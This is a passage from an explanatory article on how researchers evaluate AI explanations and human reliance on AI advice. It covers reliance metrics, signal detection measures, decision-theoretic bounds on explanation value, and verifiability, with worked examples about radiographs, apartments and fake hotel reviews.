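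Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. By the standard of forward simulation, this was the clear winner. But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the eight-feature black box. Moving closer would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, without following it any more closely. (The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.)

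Seeing the model's weights made participants do worse on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it by adding $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who saw the weights had the information needed to notice this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than those with a black-box model did.

Information overload is the most likely reason that seeing the model's weights made people worse at catching its mistake. This disadvantage disappeared in the fourth experiment among participants who saw a message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. It also disappeared in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Forward simulation correctly measured how well people knew the model, but catching this mistake required them to notice something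 strange about the apartment. An estate agent might have noticed it without the message, and the experiments covered only lay people and one kind of model. They still show that people who can predict a model's output do not necessarily correct its mistakes.

### Trusting an explanation and using it

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. A physician may follow a risk score they distrust because there is no time for anything else, or overrule a system they think highly of. Studies usually measure trust with agreement scales, such as rating "I trust this AI" from 1 to 5, and often add questions about usefulness, satisfaction and how well people felt they understood. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 user studies and sorted their measures of explainability into six categories. Ratings are relevant to whether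 people will adopt a tool, but they are weaker evidence about what people will do with it.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested the same two kinds of explanation in a simplified task and in a decision-making task. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, judged whether the fat content of each meal was above a given percentage. It explained half of its judgments with four photographs of similar meals and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

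In the simplified task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred after predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
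| Preferred after making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made decisions preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer errors with them. Accuracy on the prediction task would not have prevented this mistake, because it did not differ between the two explanations. Participants in that task did prefer the similar meals, but they found that kind of explanation less demanding, so their preference probably had little to do with catching errors.

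Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can make a decision without reading it. A third study supports this. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. The groups were small and the stakes were low, but both online experiments gave the same main results when the researchers repeated them.

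Ratings and behaviour are also only loosely linked in larger samples. Sun compared participants' answers to a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation with how often they used the AI's explanations was weaker, at 0.26. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, so if an explanation sends users to the evidence, a lower rating could be a sign that it is working.

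### Counting changed decisions

To measure how advice affects a decision, researchers need to know what the user would have decided without it. In the usual design, the user gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) set out how different scoring methods treat each pattern, including the older method, which ignores the first answer.

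| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older score | What the advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Nothing visible |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Unclear |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | User missed a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | User accepted a correction |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | User gave up a right answer |
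| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | User kept a right answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Unclear |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Nothing visible |

The older score counts the top row as overreliance, although the user was wrong before seeing any advice. It counts the bottom row as appropriate reliance, although the user may have ignored the adviser altogether. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that use only the cases where exactly one of the two, user or adviser, starts out right:

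Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose a physician judges whether each of 100 radiographs shows signs of cancer, and then sees an adviser's opinion on each. Her first answer and the adviser's are both right in 45 cases and both wrong in 5, and she keeps her answer in all 50. In 30 cases she is wrong and the adviser is right, and she corrects her answer in 18 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 18/30 = 0.6. In the other 20 cases she is right and the adviser is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 14, so her relative self-reliance is 14/20 = 0.7. She ends up with 45 + 18 + 14 = 77 right answers, compared with 65 before she saw the advice and 75 for the adviser.

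Other common measures leave out part of this information. Her final answer matches the advice in 74 of the 100 cases (the agreement fraction), and she changes her mind in 24 (the switch fraction). Neither number depends on whether the advice was right. Her accuracy after an initial disagreement, 32 out of 50 or 0.64, does depend on that, but it doesn't distinguish between rejecting right advice and giving up a right answer.

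Cabitza and colleagues measure the adviser's influence with odds ratios. To measure automation bias, they take the odds that in a given case the user received wrong advice and gave up a right answer (6 to 94), and divide them by the odds that she received wrong advice and kept a right answer (14 to 86). The result here is about 0.39. A value above 1 would mean that wrong advice overturned right answers more often than not.

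For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the change in the user's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the user's first estimate. Someone who first values an apartment at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. The measure is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, and it doesn't reflect whether the advice was good. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it in their third experiment and again found no meaningful difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

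Asking people for a first answer can change how they decide, which is a practical drawback of every measure that uses one. In the apartment experiments, people who had first set their own prices no longer did worse when they could see the model's weights. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected a first answer. The results of those 20 may not hold for a physician who sees the risk score as soon as the radiograph opens.

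### Good bets that turn out badly

Every measure based on outcomes counts it as overreliance when a user who would have been right follows wrong advice, even if following the advice was the better choice given what the user knew. Suppose an adviser is right about 90% of patients and its user about 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 yes-or-no cases, they would disagree on about 34, and the adviser would be right in 27 of them. A user with no other information would therefore do better to follow the adviser whenever they disagree, but would be counted as overrelying on it in the other 7 cases.

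Under the usual standard, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, a user should accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Nobody can apply this standard until the result is known, and identical decisions can receive opposite grades. Suppose a lender follows an adviser's recommendation to approve two loan applications with identical details, but only one borrower repays. By this standard, the lender relied on the advice appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other.

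They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which reliance is appropriate if the user accepts advice when the adviser can be expected to do better than the user, and rejects it otherwise. By this standard, the user who followed the 90% accurate adviser relied on it appropriately, even though its advice was wrong.

That judgement depends on what information the user had. A track record alone supports only a policy of always following the better party. Details of the case can justify exceptions. Fok and Weld compare this to photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know snow misleads it. The recommendation itself can also justify exceptions. For example, a physician who knows that an adviser rarely raises false alarms could accept its positive findings and study only the negative ones. If a heatmap showed that the model had reacted to a surgical clip, following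 the model would be a poor strategy despite its 90% record.

Strategy grading is fairer to the user but harder to carry out. To grade by outcome, an experimenter only has to look up whether the advice was right, whereas strategy grading requires estimating how well the adviser and the user would do on cases of a given kind, and people can disagree about which details a reasonable user would have noticed. Most studies therefore still grade by outcome, which can give a low score to a user with a good strategy. For example, a user who has no way to spot the 90% accurate adviser's errors does as well as possible by always following it, but gets a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0.

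A perfect reliance score doesn't guarantee good decisions, either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their adviser is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell when it is right. Both accept its advice exactly when they should, so their outcome-graded reliance is near-perfect. With the adviser, Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake 55%. Fok and Weld therefore suggest that researchers who do not grade strategies should drop the term "appropriate reliance" and measure overall performance.

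### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

A user can follow an adviser about as often as is sensible, but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats the rate and the choice of cases as separate problems. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user goes with the AI. The physician with 100 radiographs disagreed with her adviser 50 times and adopted its answer in 24 of those cases, 18 where it was right and 6 where it was wrong, so her reliance level is 24/50 = 0.48.

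They then compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. Suppose, for simplicity, that the radiographs contain enough detail for this ideal physician to settle every disagreement correctly. She adopts the advice in 30 of the 50 disagreements, a reliance level of 0.6, and gets 95 cases right. She misses the other five because she and the adviser both start out wrong. The same benchmark helps researchers estimate how much an explanation could add.

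If the ideal physician is limited to the real one's reliance level, she can adopt the advice only 24 times. She uses all 24 on cases where the advice is right and gets 89 cases right, compared with 77 for the real physician.

- Reliance loss is the drop from 95 to 89, which comes from following the adviser too seldom.
- Discrimination loss is the drop from 89 to 77, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

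Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the ideal score and the score of the better party alone, which is 95 − 75 = 20. This gives a reliance loss of 0.3 and a discrimination loss of 0.6.

They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with AI help. Explanations had improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused very little of their loss. Most of it was discrimination loss, so advising participants to trust the AI less would have addressed only the smaller problem.

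Guo and colleagues used an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews to compare heatmaps with a plain statement of the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but discrimination loss was smaller when people were told the accuracy.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker could have known. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that this decision-maker could work out the true answer from each case, which is close to judging decisions with hindsight. They repeated the analysis with coarser information and reached the same conclusions.

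### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory offers another way to separate how well users judge advice from how willing they are to accept it. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses it to model people working with a system that classifies cases. Applied to advice, the theory treats each recommendation as more or less convincing to the user. Right advice is more convincing on average than wrong advice, but the two overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion is how convincing advice must be for the user to accept it.

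Researchers estimate both from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right advice that the user accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. The function Z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that Z(0.5) = 0, Z(0.84) is about 1, and Z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

d′ measures how well a user tells right advice from wrong. It is 0 if the user accepts both equally often, whether that is rarely or almost always, and it rises as the user gets better at telling them apart. The criterion c is negative for a user who accepts advice readily and positive for one who is reluctant to accept it.

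The physician accepted 60% of the right advice that contradicted her and 30% of the wrong advice. Her sensitivity is 0.25 − (−0.52), which is about 0.78 using the unrounded values, and her criterion is 0.14. Suppose explanations are added and she accepts 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
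| Right first answers kept | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Right final answers | 77 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Reliance loss | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.14 | −0.42 |

The explanations mostly make the physician readier to take advice and hardly improve her ability to recognise good advice. She still makes two more correct diagnoses, because the adviser is right in 30 of the 50 disagreements, and a study that reported only accuracy would attribute this gain to the explanations. If the adviser were right in only 20, the same change would leave her with two fewer correct diagnoses.

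In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. However, people did not get better at overruling wrong advice. They overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. According to the paper, the gain should not be read as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

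Users can also both have poor sensitivity and be too reluctant to take advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People adopted right advice that contradicted their first answer only 34% of the time, and they kept their first answer 80% of the time when the contradicting advice was wrong. Treating these averages as a hit rate of 0.34 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6. Using their own model, Berger and colleagues likewise concluded that people discriminate poorly between right and wrong advice and use too little of it.

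The formulas also apply to the decisions themselves, as in the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026). A hit is then a biopsy for a patient who has cancer, and a false alarm is a biopsy for one who does not. Missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy, so a physician has good reason to lean towards ordering, and a criterion away from zero isn't necessarily a mistake. She might also reasonably use two different criteria, requiring less evidence of her own when the adviser has flagged the patient than when it has not.

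### One session or many months

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' decision task spent about ten minutes with the AI, whereas a physician may use the same adviser for years. Over that time she might learn where it fails, stop reading its explanations, or lose some of her own skill. If a faithful explanation gradually helps users learn how a model behaves, a ten-minute test would not measure that benefit. Short experiments can also exclude such learning by design. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues put the misleading apartments at the end of their first experiment because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

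*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and finds that only 51 dealt with the possibility that users' behaviour changes with exposure. It defines four effects that a longer trial should estimate. As an illustration, suppose physicians diagnose 70% of patients correctly before they have ever used an adviser, 78% on their first day with it, 74% after six months of constant use, and 66% if it is then taken away.

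| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 78 − 70 = +8 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 74 − 78 = −4 |
| Global | Long use against no use | 74 − 70 = +4 |
| Skilling | Adviser withdrawn after long use against no use | 66 − 70 = −4 |

A single-session study measures roughly the immediate effect, which here is twice the lasting benefit. The benefit shrinks with use (the habituation effect), and physicians have become worse at working alone (the skilling effect). Either effect could go the other way if users learned when to ignore an adviser, or learned enough from its explanations to do better without it.

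Even a long trial can mismeasure the effect of advice if the same physicians handle cases with and without it, because earlier exposure affects their unassisted decisions. This happens in some trials that decide at random, for each patient, whether the physician sees the advice. If the physicians in the example had adapted as fully as constant users, such a trial would show a gain of 8 points, from 66% to 74%, when the true global effect is 4 points.

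Wang and Baiocchi instead randomise the physicians. Some always have the adviser, some never do, some start using it at different times, and others lose it at different times. This design lets researchers estimate all four effects without bias, but less precisely for a given number of physicians. If only the global effect matters, a simpler trial that gives half of the physicians the adviser throughout can be more efficient. The framework assumes that the adviser makes a single recommendation and does not change during the trial, so it does not yet cover chatbots that users can question at length and that developers update every few weeks.

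## What information an explanation can add

A trial might find that explanations raise physicians' accuracy by three percentage points. Whether that is a good result depends on how much better the physicians could have done, which the trial does not measure. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues estimate the possible improvement by comparing people with the ideal decision-maker from the research on reliance. They also prove that an ordinary explanation, such as a heatmap, cannot improve this ideal decision-maker's decisions, so if it helps real people, it does so by making up for their limits.

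### The ideal decision-maker

The framework comes from statistical decision theory. For the biopsy decision, it has these elements:

- The state is the fact that the physician needs but can't see, which is whether the disease is present.
- The actions are to order a biopsy or not.
- The utility is a score for each combination of action and state.
- The signal is everything the physician observes before choosing, which can include the patient's data, the model's prediction and an explanation.

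An ideal physician knows how often each signal occurs together with each state. When she observes a signal v, she uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of disease, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Her average score over all patients is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ],

where u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s. Nobody with the same signal can do better on average. R(∅) is her score if she observes nothing and knows only how common the disease is, so that she has to treat every patient alike. The difference, R(V) − R(∅), is the value of the signal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also defines value by optimal use, and notes that people may get less from an AI's advice because they misinterpret it or give it the wrong weight.

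### Why an explanation cannot help an ideal physician

Let X be the data about the patient, Ŷ the model's prediction and Z the explanation. Techniques such as LIME and SHAP calculate the explanation from the case and the prediction, so Z is a function of X and Ŷ. The central proposition is that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

An ideal physician who already has the case and the prediction makes equally good decisions with or without the explanation.

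The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without further knowledge of the state, the second signal can't be worth more than the original, whatever the decision. Anyone who has the case and the prediction can run the explanation technique to get the explanation, and anyone who has all three can ignore the explanation. Each set of information is therefore worth at least as much as the other, so they are worth the same. The case and prediction determine the explanation, so once both are known, seeing it can't change the probability of disease.

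The same argument applies to the prediction. If the physician can see everything the model processes, then R(X, Ŷ) = R(X), and an ideal physician has no use for the risk score either. Real physicians can use the score because they cannot calculate the exact probability of disease by looking at a radiograph.

Guo and colleagues describe several ways a physician can fall short of the ideal. A misinformed physician perceives the case imperfectly, perhaps because she overlooks a faint shadow. An explanation can help her if it is easier to use than the raw image. A misoptimising physician has the right probabilities but acts on them inconsistently, for example because she is short of time. She might check whether a heatmap fits what she knows and follow the prediction when it does. An uninformed physician does not know how signals relate to outcomes or how often the model is right. She cannot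 use a heatmap to decide whether to accept the prediction, so she needs something more direct, such as the probability that it is correct.

### The biopsy example in numbers

Suppose a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not doing one scores 0.5 either way. A biopsy is then worthwhile if the probability of disease is above one half. Of 100 patients, 30 have radiographs with pattern A, and 24 of them have the disease. The other 70 have pattern B, and 6 of them have the disease.

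A physician who ignores the radiographs knows only that 30% of the patients are diseased. Her best policy is to biopsy nobody, which scores 50. An ideal physician biopsies everyone with pattern A, where the probability of disease is 80%, and nobody with pattern B, where it is about 9%. She scores 24 for the biopsies and 35 for the patients she leaves alone, for a total of 59.

A real physician might notice pattern A only half the time. She biopsies 15 of the 30 patients, of whom 12 are diseased, and scores 12 + 42.5 = 54.5. Then the software adds a heatmap that draws her attention to the pattern, and she biopsies 27 of the 30, the same proportion of whom are diseased.

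| | Biopsies | Disease found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the radiographs | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Physician without the heatmap | 15 | 12 | 54.5 |
| Physician with the heatmap | 27 | 21.6 | 58.1 |
| Ideal use of the radiographs | 30 | 24 | 59 |

The heatmap adds 3.6 points, even though it contains only information that was already in the radiograph. No heatmap can raise her score above 59.

The room for improvement also depends on the utilities. If leaving a patient alone scored 0.85, a biopsy would not be worthwhile even for pattern A. If it scored 0.05, a biopsy would be worthwhile for everyone. In both cases the ideal physician treats all 100 patients alike, so the radiographs have no value for the decision, although they are just as informative about the disease. When the right utilities are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of thresholds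 and reporting the lowest value.

### Three values of an explanation

The theoretical value is R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain from the case data. In the example it is 59 − 50 = 9 points per 100 patients, or 0.09 per patient. It depends only on the decision and the data, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is low, researchers have chosen a task where explanations can help only a little.

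The human-complementary value is the part of this value that people's unaided decisions do not already capture. To calculate it, researchers imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the physician's decisions but not the radiographs. In the example, this decision-maker could do no better than copy the physician's decisions, which would score 54.5. The human-complementary value is therefore 59 − 54.5 = 4.5.

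The behavioural value is what people actually gain from having the explanation. For this physician, the heatmap's behavioural value was 58.1 − 54.5 = 3.6, which is 80% of the possible gain.

The imaginary decision-maker in the second calculation matters when people make systematic mistakes. Suppose another physician biopsies everyone with pattern A and half of those with pattern B. Only 27 of her 65 biopsies find disease, and she scores 44.5. An ideal decision-maker who knew only her choices would order no biopsies and score 50. If an explanation raised her score to 59, its behavioural value would be 14.5, more than the theoretical value of 9. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling participants how common the disease is could have produced some of the gain.

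Estimating the theoretical value requires past cases with known outcomes. Every real radiograph is different, so an ideal decision-maker could score perfectly by memorising the outcome for each image. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar cases into clusters, learn the best action for each cluster from half of the data, and accept only groupings that work almost as well on the other half. Estimating the human-complementary value also requires people to decide the cases without explanations, and estimating the behavioural value requires an experiment that assigns explanations at random. Someone who sees the full radiograph has more detailed information than the clusters provide, and could in principle beat the benchmark. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and advise showing participants the clustered version too, which is hard to do with images or text.

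They tried the method on MIMIC, a database of hospital records and chest radiographs, and found a theoretical value of about 0.12 per patient, roughly a quarter of the score without any signal. They also calculated how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from the explanation alone. Examples of similar past patients were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but every explanation was far less informative than the radiograph. Most of the potential therefore lay in helping people get more information from the image. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but no physicians took part. A rule-based program derived the "human" decisions from radiology reports, and the disease was heart dysfunction inferred from blood tests, so the figure doesn't measure how much real physicians miss.

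*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a study with human participants in which an AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible information value and people's own decisions carried about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their decisions still carried only 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone carried. Seeing the predictions also did little to help people use the other signals available to them. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes explanations that address such gaps by pointing people to signals that the AI's predictions reflect but human decisions do not.

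### Two experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the three values to two earlier experiments. In one, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were fake. A simple model was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The last column gives the behavioural values from the reanalysis.

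| What participants saw | Accuracy | Gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% | |
| Review and AI's label | 61.9% | |
| The same, with two similar reviews | 69.7% | 0.08 |
| The same, with a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% | 0.10 |
| The same, with randomly highlighted words | | 0.07 |
| Review, AI's label and AI's accuracy | 74.6% | |

In the other experiment, from Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), participants' tasks included judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. Four kinds of explanation on the two sets of reviews produced gains between −0.02 and 0.01.

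The experiments gave their control groups different information, which affects how their results compare. The gains in detecting fake reviews are relative to a control group that saw the AI's label but not its accuracy. Participants who saw the heatmap did 2.1 points worse than those who were told the accuracy, and participants who saw similar reviews did 4.9 points worse, so one sentence about the AI's accuracy helped more than either explanation. In the sentiment experiment, the control group saw the AI's confidence in each recommendation, so the explanations had to improve on a stronger baseline. Participants in that experiment were also about as accurate as the AI, so they had little to gain from following it more often.

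Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the available information. In the fake-review task, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. In the sentiment task, nearly all the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. The researchers conclude that their framework would have predicted the poor result. This conclusion goes a little too far, because by their own account an explanation with no information of its own can still help people make better use of the information in the case.

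The effect of random highlighting is hard to explain by the information it adds. Ten words picked at random give no evidence of whether a review is fake and do not direct readers to the revealing parts of the text, yet highlighting them produced about 70% of the real heatmap's gain. The most likely reason is that highlighting of any kind made people more willing to follow the AI. Lai and Tan found that participants followed it 78.7% of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, both higher than with the label alone.

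Simple arithmetic shows how far this could go. If people follow an AI that is right 87% of the time in a share t of cases, without regard to whether it is right, their accuracy is

0.87t + 0.13(1 − t) = 0.13 + 0.74t.

Following the AI 5.3 percentage points more often would raise accuracy by about 3.9 points, enough to account for the real heatmap's entire advantage over the random one. Lai and Tan take this difference in how often people followed the AI as evidence that they got something of value from the real heatmap. People may have done so without getting better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Random highlighting may also have made some people read more carefully, since participants who saw it followed right labels significantly more often than wrong ones.

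In this task, following the AI more often was almost the only way to improve. Guo and colleagues had already reanalysed the same data in their 2024 paper on measuring reliance, and found that even an ideal combination of people's judgements and the AI's would barely beat always following the AI. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that an explanation helped people understand the case. To test whether it did, an experiment needs a meaningless explanation as a placebo, which Lai and Tan included but many studies lack.

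### When the assumptions do not hold

The proposition applies only to users who can see everything the model processed. Suppose the software compares each radiograph with last year's, which the physician has not seen, and gives all 30 patients with pattern A the same "raised risk" label. The nodule has grown in 22 of them, and 21 of those are diseased. Of the 8 without growth, only 3 are diseased. An ideal physician who sees only the current radiograph biopsies all 30 and scores 59. If the explanation mentions growth, even she gains new information, and she can skip the biopsy for those 8 and score 60.

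It is often unclear whether a user lacks information or has not used it. A physician may have access to a patient's full record but no time to read it. Under the framework, she already has the information, so an adviser that points out the important sentence makes up for a human limit. *ComplLLM* (2026) trains language models to find and explain signals in the available text that decision-makers have not used.

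Users may also know things the model does not. Suppose the physician has learned from talking to her patients that 4 of the 6 healthy people with pattern A have scars from an old infection, which look the same on a radiograph. An ideal physician would leave those 4 alone and score 61. A heatmap would still add nothing, since she could work it out from the radiograph. But a benchmark based on the model's inputs would put the best possible score at 59, which is too low. To detect such private knowledge, Guo and colleagues check whether an ideal decision-maker who has the model's inputs does better when also given people's unaided decisions.

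Real users often handle private knowledge badly. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on college advising, cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people blended their own judgement with an algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. A heatmap over the scar could show the physician that she should put her own knowledge first for this patient. Even a general warning that a model is unreliable might help by prompting people to use what they know. Guo and colleagues therefore reject the idea that an explanation must let the user verify the advice.

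The least realistic assumption is that users know how signals relate to outcomes. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved that if someone lacks this knowledge entirely and has already seen the model's prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't improve their judgement of the right answer or of whether the model is wrong. Their example is an alien who knows no human language and is sorting texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with sport but can't tell whether the model is right to do so, so the alien's best policy is to follow the model every time.

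Explanations derived from a model can help only users who know enough to recognise whether a reason is good or bad but would not have thought of it themselves. An ideal physician already knows everything an explanation could tell her, and a user who knows nothing about medicine has nothing to compare it with.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Everyone saw an AI's prediction with the more important feature highlighted. For some participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", so general knowledge was of little use. These participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names. Because both groups saw explanations, this shows only that people defer more when they know less. To isolate the explanation's effect, the researchers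 looked at participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with the same predictions 90.7% of the time when the AI highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age. The profiles were artificial and the study measured agreement, so it can't show whether participants' decisions became more accurate.

An explanation can also teach users something they can apply to later cases. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake hotel review. The reason is that people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A user who works this out can apply it without the model. Chen and colleagues also suggest adding information about errors, which a heatmap lacks, such as a note that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature.

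Language-model advisers often support their recommendations with sources they have retrieved, and the value of a source depends partly on what it is about. A pathology report from another hospital is new evidence about this patient, and could improve even an ideal physician's decision if she had not seen it. A clinical trial or guideline is evidence about how signals relate to outcomes in general. It could help a real physician who does not know that relationship, but not the ideal physician, who knows it by definition.

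Lai and Tan's experiment offered a modest version of such general evidence by showing participants two similar reviews from the model's training data, one genuine and one fake, with their true labels. Participants who saw these examples without the AI's label did not guess significantly better than those who had no help. When shown with the AI's label, the examples added 0.08, hardly more than the 0.07 that random highlighting added, so there is little sign that people learned much from them about fake reviews.

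## Whether the user can check the advice

An explanation can help a physician get more out of a radiograph without showing her whether the AI's recommendation is right. Fok and Weld doubt that such help is enough for complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They argue that an explanation contributes to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the user check the recommendation, a property they call verifiability.

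### The argument from verifiability

The argument has four steps:

1. A user who always accepts the advice is exactly as accurate as the AI, and a user who always ignores it gains nothing from it. To beat both, the user has to separate right advice from wrong.
2. An explanation helps with this only if it lets the user check the recommended answer.
3. Most explanations describe how the model produced its output, which does not let the user check the answer.
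4. Most explanations therefore do not lead to complementary performance.

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI claims that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the claim or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the user can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may mean exploring many dead ends, but the time needed to check one depends only on its length. The user can accept every valid path and work only on the mazes where the AI's path is invalid. The two can then do better together even if the AI is less accurate than the user. Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match.

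Checking the path can show that the maze has a solution but not that it has none, because another path may work even if this one crosses a wall. How much the check helps also depends on the question. If the user wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit shows that the user can reach it, but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but the user would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

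When an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, a judge might see the prediction along with the features that influenced it most, such as age and number of previous arrests. The judge can confirm these features, but they don't determine what the defendant will do, which depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. No explanation could let the judge check the prediction the way a user can check a path through a maze.

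Explanations of the model's process can still expose a blatant mistake, such as a lung-cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. According to Fok and Weld, this seldom leads to complementary performance. The AI's reason for a wrong answer can be plausible, so the explanation doesn't alert the user to the error. And a user who notices a bad reason may reject an answer that is nevertheless right. Even a user who doesn't reject it still has to work out the case from scratch.

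Highlighting part of a text can let the user check an AI's answer in some tasks but not in others. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, it can highlight the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, and that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. If it labels a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the highlight is weak evidence for the label, because the rest of the review may call the film terrible.

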